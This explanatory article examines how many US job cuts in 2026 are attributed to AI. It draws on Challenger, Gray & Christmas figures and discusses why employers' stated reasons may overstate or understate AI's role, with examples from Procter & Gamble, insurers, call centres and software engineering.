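The most quoted count of jobs lost to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off staff find new work. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts the total at 75,321 for November 2026 and 692,510 for the year so far.

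Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the November cuts, or 28%, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial site's account of the same figures. From January to November, they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, or 21% of the total. In the same months a year earlier, they blamed it for 54,694 cuts, or less than 5% of the total, according to BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025).

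The AI count has therefore risen by 160%, while cuts for all other reasons have fallen by half, from about 1.12 million to 550,000. A drop in government cuts accounts for more than half of the decline in the overall total. As for the rest of the pattern, AI may be putting more people out of work while the economy otherwise improves, or employers may now be blaming AI for cuts they would have attributed to something else in 2025. Challenger's count can't show which is happening because, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out, it records the reasons employers give and doesn't independently measure what caused each cut.

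The monthly figures also vary widely. Employers attributed 112,713 cuts to AI through July, fewer than 9,000 from August through October combined, and 21,000 in November. Much of the November figure may come from a single company. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods maker, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. In Ohio, where the company is based, announced cuts rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. Challenger counts cuts when employers announce them, so the November total probably includes jobs that will still exist in 2029.

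Even taken at face value, the cuts attributed to AI average only about 13,000 a month in 2026, while BCG's low estimate of job losses works out to 275,000 a month. But Challenger counts only the cuts that employers announce. Its total for all reasons is about 63,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.6 million layoffs and discharges in the official statistics. It misses layoffs that small firms don't announce and jobs that disappear when large firms stop replacing people who leave.

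### Whether AI was the reason

Suppose a company with 100 support staff loses a fifth of its customers and installs an AI system that handles a quarter of the work. The loss of customers would reduce the staff it needs to 80, and the AI would then reduce that to 60. If the AI came first, it would reduce the number from 100 to 75. So AI accounts for 20 or 25 of the 40 lost jobs, depending on which change is counted first. The company could attribute all 40 to AI or all 40 to the market, and Challenger would record whichever reason it gave.

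Companies have good reasons to attribute job cuts to AI, since investors would rather hear that software has made staff unnecessary than that sales are falling or that managers hired too many people. In its April report, BCG warned that some restructurings "that would have occurred regardless" would probably be attributed to AI, and that this would spread fear. It also noted that some companies were freezing hiring before AI had produced any results. AI is the reason for those freezes, even though it isn't doing anyone's work. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that "we are not seeing" AI replace workers en masse "in the labor data".

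The warning serves BCG's commercial interests, since the firm sells redesign as the alternative to crude cuts. It is still sensible, and it is consistent with McKinsey's finding that companies expect AI to affect their headcount much more than it has so far.

Other companies have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Announcing that AI has replaced people can alarm the remaining staff. BCG advises chief executives to present AI in most roles as a way to create value instead of a threat to jobs. An employer that followed this advice would be reluctant to cite AI as the reason for a layoff, even when it was the main one. A company may also cite "restructuring" when AI made the restructuring possible.

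Challenger's count of job cuts probably overstates AI's part in announced layoffs, because so many of the announcements describe plans. It almost certainly understates AI's effect on the number of jobs, because payroll records show that the change among young workers comes through reduced hiring, which the count doesn't include.

### What companies have done

Procter & Gamble's plan fits BCG's timetable but perhaps not its model, which leaves out most robots. The planned cuts are to the product-supply workforce, which makes and ships goods. CFi.CN attributes the cuts to automation without saying how much is language models and how much is machinery. If it is mostly machinery, the losses would come on top of BCG's 10% to 15%.

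The insurance industry is a closer match. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record and slightly more than in November 2008. CFi.CN reports that Allstate is reducing staff as part of an AI efficiency programme. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, says in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that insurers and consumer goods makers now cite AI, "not just technology companies". In April, BCG had classed insurance sales agents as open to substitution. The industry totals don't show whether the cuts fell on agents, claims handlers or head office staff, so they support BCG's view of the industry more than its view of sales agents.

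Using AI to answer routine questions doesn't always lead to job cuts. Andy Challenger told *Human Resources Director* about a large company that built an AI system on its employee handbook and benefits records. The system now answers questions that employees used to take to human resources, and the HR staff spend the time on longer conversations about people's careers. The account is second-hand, and Challenger didn't name the company. The work is much like a call centre's, with a fixed number of people asking mostly predictable questions, and BCG's model would class it as substituted. The company apparently had other work for the same staff to do.

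Some employers have cut too many jobs and had to hire again. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, cites a Careerminds survey of 600 human resources professionals in which a third of companies spent more on restaffing than they had saved through layoffs. The exact share is not very reliable, because staffing firms earn money when companies rehire and the survey relies on respondents' own estimates.

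This can happen in customer service even when the AI works perfectly. In a hypothetical call centre with 100 representatives, 60% of calls are easy and take four minutes, and the rest are hard and take nine, for an average of six. An AI system takes over all the easy calls, and a manager who looks only at the number of calls dismisses 60 people. But the easy calls took up only 40% of the working time, so the centre still needs 60 representatives and has kept 40. It has to hire 20 more, perhaps at higher pay because they now handle only hard calls. A tally of announced cuts would still show 60 jobs lost to AI, although the net loss was 40.

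BCG's model avoids this mistake by measuring tasks in hours. The example also fits what BCG's survey respondents say about being left with the complex work.

In software, AI can take over most of a task without a matching loss of jobs. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The company could still need more than a tenth of its engineers, because that share doesn't measure how much code is produced in total. If engineers used to write 100 units of code a month and the company now produces 1,000, of which AI writes 900, the engineers still write 100 and also have to specify and review the other 900.

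In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the features itself with AI coding agents. This supports BCG's argument that companies order more software when it gets cheaper to make. But software firms lose revenue when customers build their own, so some of the new work for engineers at one company may replace work for engineers at another. Technology companies have announced 178,450 job cuts so far in 2026, more than any other industry and 16% more than at the same point in 2025, although total employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing in the spring.
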